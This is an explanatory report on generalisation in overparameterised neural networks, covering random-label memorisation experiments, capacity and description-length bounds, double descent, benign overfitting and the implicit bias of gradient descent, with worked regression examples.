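# How features form in overparameterised neural networks, why these networks generalise, and when they fail

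## Basic terms and the random-label experiment

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers using examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them. Many networks have so many adjustable numbers that they could store the right answer to every training example without finding any rule that connects the examples. Older statistical advice treats this capacity as a defect, yet such networks usually do well on examples that were not in their training data. They also sometimes fail on inputs that look easy to a person. Researchers have argued for about a decade over why these networks succeed, what they compute internally when they do, and whether the same computations explain their failures.

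### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10. The smallest is simple enough to describe in full.

They cropped each image to 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 2,352 numbers. These go to a layer of 512 units, called "hidden" because its values are neither the input nor the output. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and one further number, the bias, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ten output units, one per class, then each compute a weighted sum of the 512 hidden values, and a last step turns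 the ten sums into probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The weights and biases are the parameters. The hidden layer has (2,352 + 1) × 512 of them and the output layer has (512 + 1) × 10, for a total of 1,209,866, or about 24 per training image.

Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network is. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the images. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30; one that gives the correct class 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter $w$, and moves the parameter the other way:

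$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of images, which is why the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Weight decay adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so each step also pulls the weights slightly towards zero. It is a common form of explicit regularisation, which means anything a designer adds to training to discourage complicated fits.

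### Error, interpolation and overparameterisation

Training error is the share of training images that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among images held out of training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. When Zhang and colleagues trained the small network without weight decay, it made no errors on the training images and classified 50.51% of the test images correctly, so its test error and its gap were both 49.49 percentage points. That accuracy is low, but random guessing would get only 10% right, so some of what the network learned did carry over to new images. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a network is good, because a network that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of about zero.

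A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example with zero or near-zero error, like a curve that passes through every point on a graph. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), practitioners normally train networks to this point and often well past it. The word "overfitting" is confusing here because many people use it for both a suspiciously close fit and the bad predictions they expect to follow. The review *Deep learning* (2021) uses it only for the close fit, because the bad predictions often do not follow.

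A network is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable parameters to fit its training set exactly, often even with random labels. Having 24 parameters per image suggests that a network can do this but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues did prove that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. Their proof projects the inputs onto a line, chosen so that no two land on the same point, and sorts them. It gives the network one hidden unit per example, with biases set so that the first unit is active from the first example onwards, the second from the second example onwards, and so on. Each example therefore activates exactly one new unit, so the output weights can be chosen in order, each correcting the error left by the earlier ones. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images this takes 102,352 weights, under a tenth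 of what the small classifier has, but it also takes 50,000 hidden units in a very unusual arrangement. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent could find such an arrangement, or that a layer of 512 units would be enough, so both questions need experiments.

A large network is not necessarily overparameterised in this sense. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that large language models often are not. As a network grows, its test error can rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent, so a higher parameter count does not necessarily mean a higher test error.

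As a working definition, a feature is a property of the input that a network computes internally and can use for its prediction. Researchers hold competing definitions, and the differences matter later in this report. In the small classifier, the obvious candidates are the 512 hidden values. Suppose one hidden unit has large positive weights on the blue values in the top rows of the image. It responds to sky, and a positive weight from that unit to the airplane output would make sky count as evidence for an airplane. That would help the network classify most photographs of airplanes correctly, but it would make an error more likely on a photograph of a bird in flight.

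### Three kinds of test

People can mean quite different tests when they say that a network "generalises" well. The ordinary test uses new data from the same source as the training data. Most mathematical theory of generalisation concerns this case and assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that real-world datasets do not come about that way.

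Distribution shift occurs when the test data come from a different process than the training data. The test images may be blurred, for example, or may be drawings of objects that appeared only in photographs during training. Nobody selects these inputs to cause mistakes, and the score is usually an average over all of them.

An adversary looks for a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the network's answer wrong, under a limit $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ small enough that the right answer stays the same. An image counts as correct only if the network gets it right under every permitted change. Evaluators can't check every change, so they run strong attacks and count the images the network still gets right, which gives an upper limit on the true number of correct images.

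*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports all three kinds of score for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 94.78% of the standard test images correctly, 73.46% of images with artificial corruptions, and 0.00% of images under attack. The attack could change each image by a total length of up to 0.5, which is about two steps on a brightness scale of 255 if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values. The zero is due more to ordinary training than to the task, since the best network in the same comparison, which was built to resist such attacks, scored 82.32% under attack and 95.74% without it. Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard lists each model's accuracy with and without an attack separately. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 98 CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard that were built to resist a related attack, which can shift every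 colour value by up to 8/255.

The distinction between data from the same source and data from a changed one is less clear than the definitions suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues interpreted such a drop as sensitivity to "even minute natural variations in the data distribution". If that is right, even carefully repeating the original procedure does not produce data from exactly the same source.

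Reliability is how well a network's accuracy, or its intended behaviour more broadly, holds up under distribution shift and attack. A network with excellent ordinary test accuracy can still be very unreliable.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary test but changed the training data. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, then kept those labels fixed. One frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "airplane". No rule connects such labels to the images, so a network can reach a low training error only by memorising them. They did not change the learning rate or the other training settings. The figures below are percentages for training without weight decay or random cropping. With true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set.

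| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |

AlexNet and Inception are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The small classifier can memorise random labels even with only 512 units. Training on random labels took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, the full-sized Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set, where guessing gives 0.1%. With true labels and no explicit regularisation,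 it scored 59.80% on the test set.

They also trained networks on images whose pixels were rearranged in the same random way throughout, rearranged differently for each image, or replaced with random noise. The networks fitted all of these. The most informative condition may be partial corruption, in which each label has some probability of being random. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. The same network therefore learned the remaining patterns and memorised the exceptions.

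Weight decay does not appear to be what stops memorisation on ordinary data. The small classifier scored 50.39% with it and 50.51% without. With weight decay on, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels, although AlexNet failed to converge.

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) repeated the experiment with a modified AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and Inception V3 on ImageNet, training for 250 epochs on the random labels. For each connection in a layer, they multiplied the weight by the value passing through it and recorded how often the product was large for each class. They measured how far these patterns differed between classes. For Inception V3, the average separation was 0.0081 before training, 0.0115 after training on random labels and 0.3650 after training on true labels. The corresponding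 values for the modified AlexNet were 0.0121, 0.0119 and 0.2822.

The contrast is large, but several problems weaken it as evidence. Khaitan and Banerjee give no training accuracy for the random-label networks, so readers cannot confirm that these networks had memorised anything. They analysed the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, but with random labels that accuracy stays around chance, so the choice of checkpoint is close to arbitrary. Three other measures they tried on the same networks showed no consistent pattern. They also write that the entropy (roughly, the variability) of each class's pattern falls after training on true ImageNet labels, but in their table it rises from 0.0426 to 0.2993. The work is suggestive evidence that the two kinds of training leave different internal structure, while the evidence that networks can memorise random labels still comes from the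 original accuracies.

### What follows from it, and what does not

The same network, trained with the same procedure, can memorise random labels or learn a rule that works on new images. Its size and architecture therefore cannot by themselves explain why it generalises, because they are the same in both cases. This also weakens a common type of guarantee, which bounds the test error by the training error plus a term for how well the model class can fit coin-flip labels (its Rademacher complexity). For a network that can fit any such labels, this term is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound still holds but gives no useful limit on the test error.

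Wilson objects that none of this is unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels and degrades gradually as the corruption grows. A polynomial of order 150 can fit pure noise and still describe simple data sensibly, provided that its higher-order terms are penalised more heavily. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a fixed similarity measure on raw pixels, with no regularisation, gave a test error of 46% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the small classifier. These results refute any claim that neural networks are unique in this respect, but they don't show which of the fitting solutions a given network favours. Wilson himself counts the learning of internal representations among the things that set networks apart.

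Networks treat real data differently from noise. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts. With real data, many examples were classified correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, as one would expect if some examples fit a common pattern better than others. With noise, the examples differed much less. A network's ability to memorise everything shows its capacity, here the amount of data it can store, but not how much of that capacity it uses on real labels.

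Networks trained on true labels also appear to memorise some details of individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) on true ImageNet labels. They added a layer trained to predict a random label for each image, and blocked that layer's errors from influencing the rest of the network. The layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer failed on top of an untrained network, so ordinary training must have built in the detail about individual images. Suppressing that detail raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it for another network on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Memorisation and rule-learning therefore seem able to coexist in a network,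 and memorisation does not always harm rule-learning.

A network trained on random labels still learns from the images, even though the labels carry no information, although Khaitan and Banerjee concluded from their heatmaps that no meaningful learning had taken place. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed that the weights come to line up with the main directions of variation in the images, and that the trained network can then learn a new task faster than one that starts from scratch.

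Networks trained on the same random labels disagree about new images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and 20 with random labels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The networks trained on true labels gave similar predictions on test images. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and contradicted one another more as training went on. All 20 fit the same 50,000 random labels, and their starting weights determined what they predicted on other images. With true labels, training somehow finds functions that resemble one another and work on new images, even though countless other functions would also fit the training set. This raises the question of which of these functions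 training finds and which features that function uses.

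## Why the number of parameters does not fix the test error

Neural networks are a very rich class of functions, and the random-label experiment is good evidence for this. A rich class permits a large gap between training error and test error, but it does not follow that a trained network will probably have one. The traditional argument that very large networks should predict badly relies on this mistaken inference.

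### What a capacity bound guarantees

Let $\hat R(f)$ be the error of a function $f$ on $n$ training examples and $R(f)$ its error on new data from the same source. Classical theorems cover a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ at once, such as every function that one network can compute under some setting of its weights. They have roughly this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

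$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \text{capacity}_n(\mathcal{F}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The capacity term measures the range of functions in the class. It can be the Rademacher complexity mentioned earlier or depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) points out that both measures grow with the parameter count and often give trivial bounds for modern language models.

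If the capacity term is small, the gap between training and test error is small for every function in the class, but if it is large, the theorem gives only a high upper bound, and the actual gap can be anywhere below it. For instance, the small Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so a bound that covers both cases must be at least 90 points.

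The pessimistic conclusion about test error follows only if we also assume that training picks a function no better than an arbitrary one among those that fit the data. This assumption is about training, and the number of parameters is not evidence for it.

### Double descent

The textbook account of model size divides test error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because the model cannot express the true pattern. Variance is the error that comes from chance features of the training set, including its noise. Larger models should have less bias and more variance, so test error should fall and then rise as models grow, in a U shape.

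The U shape is only the first part of the test error curve. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the error climbing until the model is just large enough to fit the training set exactly, a point called the interpolation threshold, and then falling again. Researchers had seen this pattern in particular models as early as 1989, and Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named it double descent in 2019.

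For a simple regression, the threshold lies where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples. For deep networks, the number of parameters alone does not determine the threshold. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) places it where the size of the training set equals the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit with almost no error. By this definition, longer training or weaker regularisation can move the threshold even if the number of parameters stays the same.

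### A regression with 100 examples

The whole effect appears in a linear regression problem that one can work out by hand. Suppose each input has $p$ independent features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The squares of the true weights sum to 1, and there are $n = 100$ training examples.

With $p < 100$, one set of weights fits the training data best. With $p > 100$, infinitely many sets fit it perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest total squared length, the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent arrives at this solution if it starts from zero. On average, the error on new inputs, beyond the noise that nobody can predict, is

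$$\sigma^2 \frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\; (p < n-1), \qquad \left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2 \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\; (p > n+1)$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the variance, and $1-n/p$ is the bias. The bias arises because 100 examples give information about the true weights along only 100 of the $p$ directions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero along the others. The last column below uses $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

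| Features $p$ | Variance factor | Bias factor | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.09 | 2.87 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The peak comes from division by small numbers. To find the weights, the method divides by the singular values of the data matrix, which measure how much the training inputs vary along each direction. At $p = 110$ the smallest of the 100 singular values is about 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the noise along that direction. At $p = 1000$ the smallest is about 22, so the division shrinks the same noise to about a twentieth.

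The test error therefore also depends strongly on label noise and regularisation. Without label noise ($\sigma^2 = 0$), this example has no peak. In a model that leaves out relevant features, their effect acts like noise, so a peak can appear even with clean labels. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights, replaces division by a singular value $s$ with multiplication by $s/(s^2+\lambda)$. At $p = 110$ the best penalty is 27.5, which cuts the factor for the weakest direction from about 2 to about 0.02. Near the threshold, more data can also increase the error. With 110 features, going from 50 to 100 examples raises the excess error from 0.76 to 2.87.

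The largest model is still poor despite the second descent. Between 200 and 1,000 features, the variance falls to a ninth of its value, but the excess error rises because the fit misses 90% of the signal at 1,000 features. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1, hardly worse than the largest model's 0.93. The small model is the best in the table. Lower variance helps only if the fit also keeps the signal, which it can't do when the features are equally strong.

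### When fitting the noise does little harm

Real data usually vary much more along some directions than others. *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) shows when this allows a minimum-norm fit to pass through every noisy label and still predict nearly as well as possible. The data must have far fewer strong directions than examples, and a very large number of weak directions that are similar in strength to one another.

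A variant of the regression shows how this works. It has the same 100 examples, but 10 features have variance 1 and carry all of the signal, while 10,000 others have variance 0.0001 and carry none, so there are about 100 parameters per example. The minimum-norm solution fits the signal mainly with the high-variance features, because they need smaller weights to produce the same effect. It fits the remainder, which is mostly noise, with tiny contributions from thousands of low-variance features.

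On a training input, the weak features' contributions add up to exactly the leftover noise, because their weights were fitted to that input. On a new input, the weak features take unrelated values and their contributions largely cancel, leaving a sum with a variance of about $0.009\,\sigma^2$. Estimating the 10 strong weights from 100 noisy examples adds about another $0.11\,\sigma^2$ to the test error, as it would in a ten-parameter model. The fit keeps about 99% of each strong weight, whereas it would have kept 1% if all 10,010 features had been equally strong.

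Lavie and colleagues show the same thing with polynomials. They fitted noisy samples of smooth functions with Legendre polynomials, a standard family whose higher-degree members are smaller on average and so need larger weights. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses low degrees as far as possible and adds small amounts of the high degrees to fit the noise. They then varied the strength of this bias towards low degrees. Below the threshold, the bias made no difference, and the result depended heavily on the number of polynomials. Above it, any sufficiently large number worked well, and the error depended instead on the strength of the bias, though only weakly.

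Overfitting can also do moderate or severe damage, which Lavie and colleagues call tempered and catastrophic overfitting. A tempered fit is roughly right everywhere, but fitting the noise makes it noticeably worse. A catastrophic fit passes through the training points and is wrong everywhere else, as happens at the peak of double descent.

The physicists Alexander Atanasov, Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan describe the protection against overfitting using renormalisation, a technique for explaining why systems with many fluctuating parts often behave simply on a large scale. According to the German news report *ChatGPT, Claude und Co* in Spektrum, they solved a simplified network mathematically and found that random fluctuations in the training data combine into a few effective parameters, which stabilise learning.

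Linear regression has a well-known effect of this kind. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, a minimum-norm fit to many examples behaves as if it had a ridge penalty, even though nobody added one. The size of the penalty is a single number $\kappa$ that solves

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} = n$$

and the fit keeps a share $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of the signal in direction $i$. With 1,000 equal features $\kappa$ is 9, so the fit keeps 10%. With the 10 strong and 10,000 weak features it is about 0.011, and the fit keeps 99% of each strong direction. Thousands of weak features thus act together as one mild penalty.

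The solved model is far simpler than a language model, and Atanasov and his colleagues claim only that renormalisation could also explain how large language models learn. Spektrum therefore goes too far in its headline, which declares the puzzle of language models solved.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

If the parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity, a better one is the length of the shortest description of the trained model. Before seeing any data, fix a code that gives every possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. Suppose the error per example ranges over an interval of width $\Delta$. For any single model $h$, the chance that the gap exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$. Now allow a total failure probability of $\delta$ and give a model with code length $L(h)$ a share $2^{-L(h)}$ of it. These shares add up to at most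 1, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model satisfies

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2^{L(h)}/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea by replacing the code with a prior probability distribution over models. The parameter count no longer appears in the formula. Describing the small CIFAR-10 classifier by storing its 1,209,866 parameters at 32 bits each would give a penalty of about 16, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If someone could describe the same classifier in 10,000 bits, the penalty would be 0.26, and with 1,000 bits it would be 0.08.

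Short descriptions are hard to find. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for neural networks, meaning one that rules out some error rates, in 2017. Later work compressed the trained weights and guaranteed an error rate of at most 40.9% for MobileViT, an ImageNet classifier. That is well above the error rates such classifiers reach in practice, but far below the 99.9% expected from guessing.

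In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grow in proportion to their training data, so the number of parameters per data point stays constant. Rounding the weights to a few bits raises the loss less in larger models, and their loss also varies less, so the bound on the gap between training and test loss tightens as the models grow.

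Rounding still gives a description that grows with the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) avoids this by describing the training process. A "student" model starts from a known state and generates candidate batches of training text from a shared random seed. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, picks a batch so that the chosen text follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Anyone with the list of choices can replay the training and rebuild the student, so the list is a complete description of the student. The number of bits needed to record each choice is roughly the divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions, which is very small once the two models are similar.

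Under this measure, larger models that reach the same loss have shorter descriptions. Qiu and colleagues trained models of 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on the same two billion characters of web text. The guaranteed test loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.) Guessing evenly among the 96 possible characters would give a loss of 4.56. When the data grew with the model, at 20 characters per parameter, the guaranteed gap at 247 million parameters was 0.26 nats. On ordinary web text with larger vocabularies, similar bounds covered models of up to a billion parameters.

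These guarantees apply to the student copy, not to the model someone would train directly. Computing the list of choices would be impractical, but the proof uses only its length. The bounds also worsen, as they should, when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. With 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the best bound came after about one pass.

Zhu and colleagues obtained bounds for a different stage of training, in which a language model is trained on problems with checkable answers. They encoded only the change to an existing four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, using very few trainable parameters. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6% to 11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy. The guarantee holds only for new problems from the same source. It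 also requires that the base model was not previously trained on the same problems, which is hard to verify for public problem sets.

Measuring in bits also gives a better sense of how much a network can memorise. Qiu and colleagues cite an empirical limit of about 4 bits per parameter for language models. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, or 0.14 bits for each parameter of the small CIFAR-10 classifier. If a limit of the same order applies to that network, memorising the labels took up only a small part of its capacity. By contrast, a language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can't memorise its whole training set. Even if each token contained just one bit of unpredictable content, the set would hold five times as much as the model could store. The model can still memorise some passages, but its low loss must come mostly from regularities in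 the text.

### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

So far, fitting noise has been at best harmless, but some exceptions are worth memorising. For example, a language model should learn that the past tense usually ends in "-ed" and also that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, built a solvable model of this task. Inputs are random vectors. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training labels follow a hidden linear rule, and the other labels are random "facts". Nothing in the data marks which labels are facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall every fact.

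To the learner, these training data are identical to data with label noise. Only the scoring differs, and that changes which methods do well. A purely linear learner has to compromise, because weights that match the rule get the facts wrong about half the time. Kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, can do both. In a large enough problem, only two numbers about the kernel matter: $\mu_1$, the strength of its linear part, which learns the rule, and $\mu_\star$, the strength of its nonlinear part, which stores the facts. For squared error, the ridge penalty that gives the best predictions on new inputs is

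$$\lambda = c\,\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2, \qquad c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

If the result is zero or negative, the best penalty is vanishingly small. The nonlinear part is subtracted from the penalty because it already has the same effect, as the weak features did in the regression. If the nonlinear part is too small, the best predictions need an extra penalty, and the learner does not store every fact. If it is too large, the learner stores every fact but learns the rule less well. At one exact ratio of the two strengths, the kernel stores every fact and reaches the lowest error possible for any kernel in this family with squared error. Choosing this ratio in advance requires knowing $\varepsilon$.

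Even with this ideal kernel, the error on the rule falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The error of the best possible method, which need not store the facts, falls faster, in proportion to one over the number of examples. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

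### Whether deep learning is special

Wilson argues more broadly that double descent and benign overfitting, like the fitting of random labels, are not peculiar to neural networks, and that existing theory can explain them. The regression examples support him because they show both effects without a network. The description-length bounds also support him because they use long-established mathematics, although he co-wrote both Finzi and colleagues' paper and Qiu and colleagues' paper.

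Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that neural networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, and that the theory leaves out the structured internal representations networks learn while fitting the data. They still value linear and kernel models as solvable cases that build intuition. The two positions are largely about different questions, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Linear models are enough to show that a model can fit noise and still predict well, but they take the strong directions as given. In the regression with 10 strong features, the signal lay in those features by construction, but in photographs the directions in which raw pixels vary most may not be the ones that distinguish a cat from a dog.

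Farné and colleagues tested this difference on images from CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were the random labels given to 1,228 automobiles among the 6,144 training images. They froze the internal features of several convolutional networks and fitted only a new output layer, with varying penalties. With the features of an untrained two-layer network, the output layer that was most accurate on new cats and dogs failed to recall a substantial share of the facts. Training the two layers before freezing them improved both classification and recall but did not remove the conflict between them. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the output layer with the lowest test error still recalled every automobile's label.

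These results come from one small task, and Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth caused the improvement or yet explain how training builds such features. But the trained and untrained two-layer networks have the same architecture, so the trained network's improvement must come from what it learned. A theory with fixed features cannot explain how good features form, although it can describe their advantage.

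## How training selects one solution among many

Suppose a model with two weights has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ and so fit the example, but gradient descent ends at one particular pair. Implicit bias is the tendency of architecture and training to reach some fitting solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty.

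Explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, changes the loss so that it differs between solutions that fit the training data equally well. Without it, these solutions all have zero loss, so which one training finds must depend on something else. One candidate is the optimiser, meaning the starting point and the rule for each step. The other is the architecture's prior over functions, which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function. If far more weight settings compute one function than another, even a random search will find it more often.

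### One equation with two answers

Let the loss be $\frac12 r^2$, where $r = w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$ is the error. The gradient of the loss is $r$ times $(1, 2)$, so every step is a multiple of $(1, 2)$. If both weights start at zero, they stay on the line $w_2 = 2w_1$. The only point on that line with zero error is $(1, 2)$. This is the minimum-norm solution, as in the earlier regressions, with a Euclidean norm of 2.24.

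Now write each weight as a difference of squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and train the four new numbers instead. The model can still reach every pair of weights. Start all four numbers at the same value $\alpha$, so that both weights again start at zero, and take very small steps. Each $u_i$ then grows, and each $v_i$ shrinks, at a rate proportional to its current size and to the input $x_i$. This gives exponentials, $u_i = \alpha e^{x_i s}$ and $v_i = \alpha e^{-x_i s}$, where $s$ rises from zero until the model fits the example. The weights are therefore

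$$w_1 = \alpha^2\left(e^{2s} - e^{-2s}\right), \qquad w_2 = \alpha^2\left(e^{4s} - e^{-4s}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is large, $s$ stays close to zero, where the exponentials are almost linear, so $w_2$ is about twice $w_1$, as before. If $\alpha$ is tiny, $s$ has to become large, which makes $w_2$ much larger than $w_1$.

| Start $\alpha$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
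| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

Training from a tiny start approaches $(0, 2.5)$, the fitting solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. This solution is also sparse, meaning some of its weights are zero.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out how this dependence on the initial scale operates for any number of weights. Among the solutions that fit, training reaches the one that minimises

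$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}$$

The loss does not include $Q_\alpha$ as an explicit term. For large $\alpha$, $Q_\alpha$ behaves like the sum of squared weights, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. The limit of large initial weights belongs to the lazy regime and the limit of small initial weights to the rich regime, which the next section covers.

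The sparse limit is harder to reach than the other. Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee for it requires an exponentially small start. Changing the first input from 1 to 1.9 shows why, because the two weights then grow at nearly the same rate. A start of 0.01 now gives $(0.97, 1.58)$, and even a start of $10^{-10}$ leaves $w_1$ at 0.22. Experiments with ordinary small starting weights may therefore show only part of the bias.

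The choice can greatly affect test error. Suppose that only $r$ of $d$ inputs affect the label. With tiny initial weights, a number of examples proportional to $r \log d$ is enough for good predictions. With large initial weights, the number must be proportional to $d$, even though both models fit the training data perfectly. If the true rule used all the inputs about equally, the bias towards sparse solutions would have no such advantage.

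### Low rank and wide margins

Matrices show a similar effect. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A 5 by 5 matrix of rank one is a column multiplied by a row, so 9 numbers determine it instead of 25. Suppose we have 15 measurements of an unknown 5 by 5 matrix, each a weighted sum of its entries. Infinitely many matrices fit all 15. If we write the unknown matrix as a product of two matrices and train both factors by gradient descent from small values, the result tends to have low rank.

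According to Woodworth and colleagues, earlier work linked this low-rank bias to the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values behave like the weights in the difference-of-squares model, because each grows faster the larger it already is. Simon and colleagues add that smaller starting values, more layers, noisier batches and explicit weight decay all strengthen the bias.

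For classifiers, the usual loss leads to a different calculation, because no finite weights reach a loss of zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all its weights. The scaling does not change any of its answers, which depend only on the direction of the weight vector. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction goes. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ that some linear boundary separates, the weights after $t$ steps are

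$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$, and $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that satisfies $y_n\,\hat w\cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every example. The direction of $\hat w$ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between itself and the nearest training examples.

The shape of the loss explains this. The contribution of an example on the correct side of the boundary falls roughly exponentially with its score. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, and the others have almost no influence. In the long run, the starting point stops affecting which solution training reaches.

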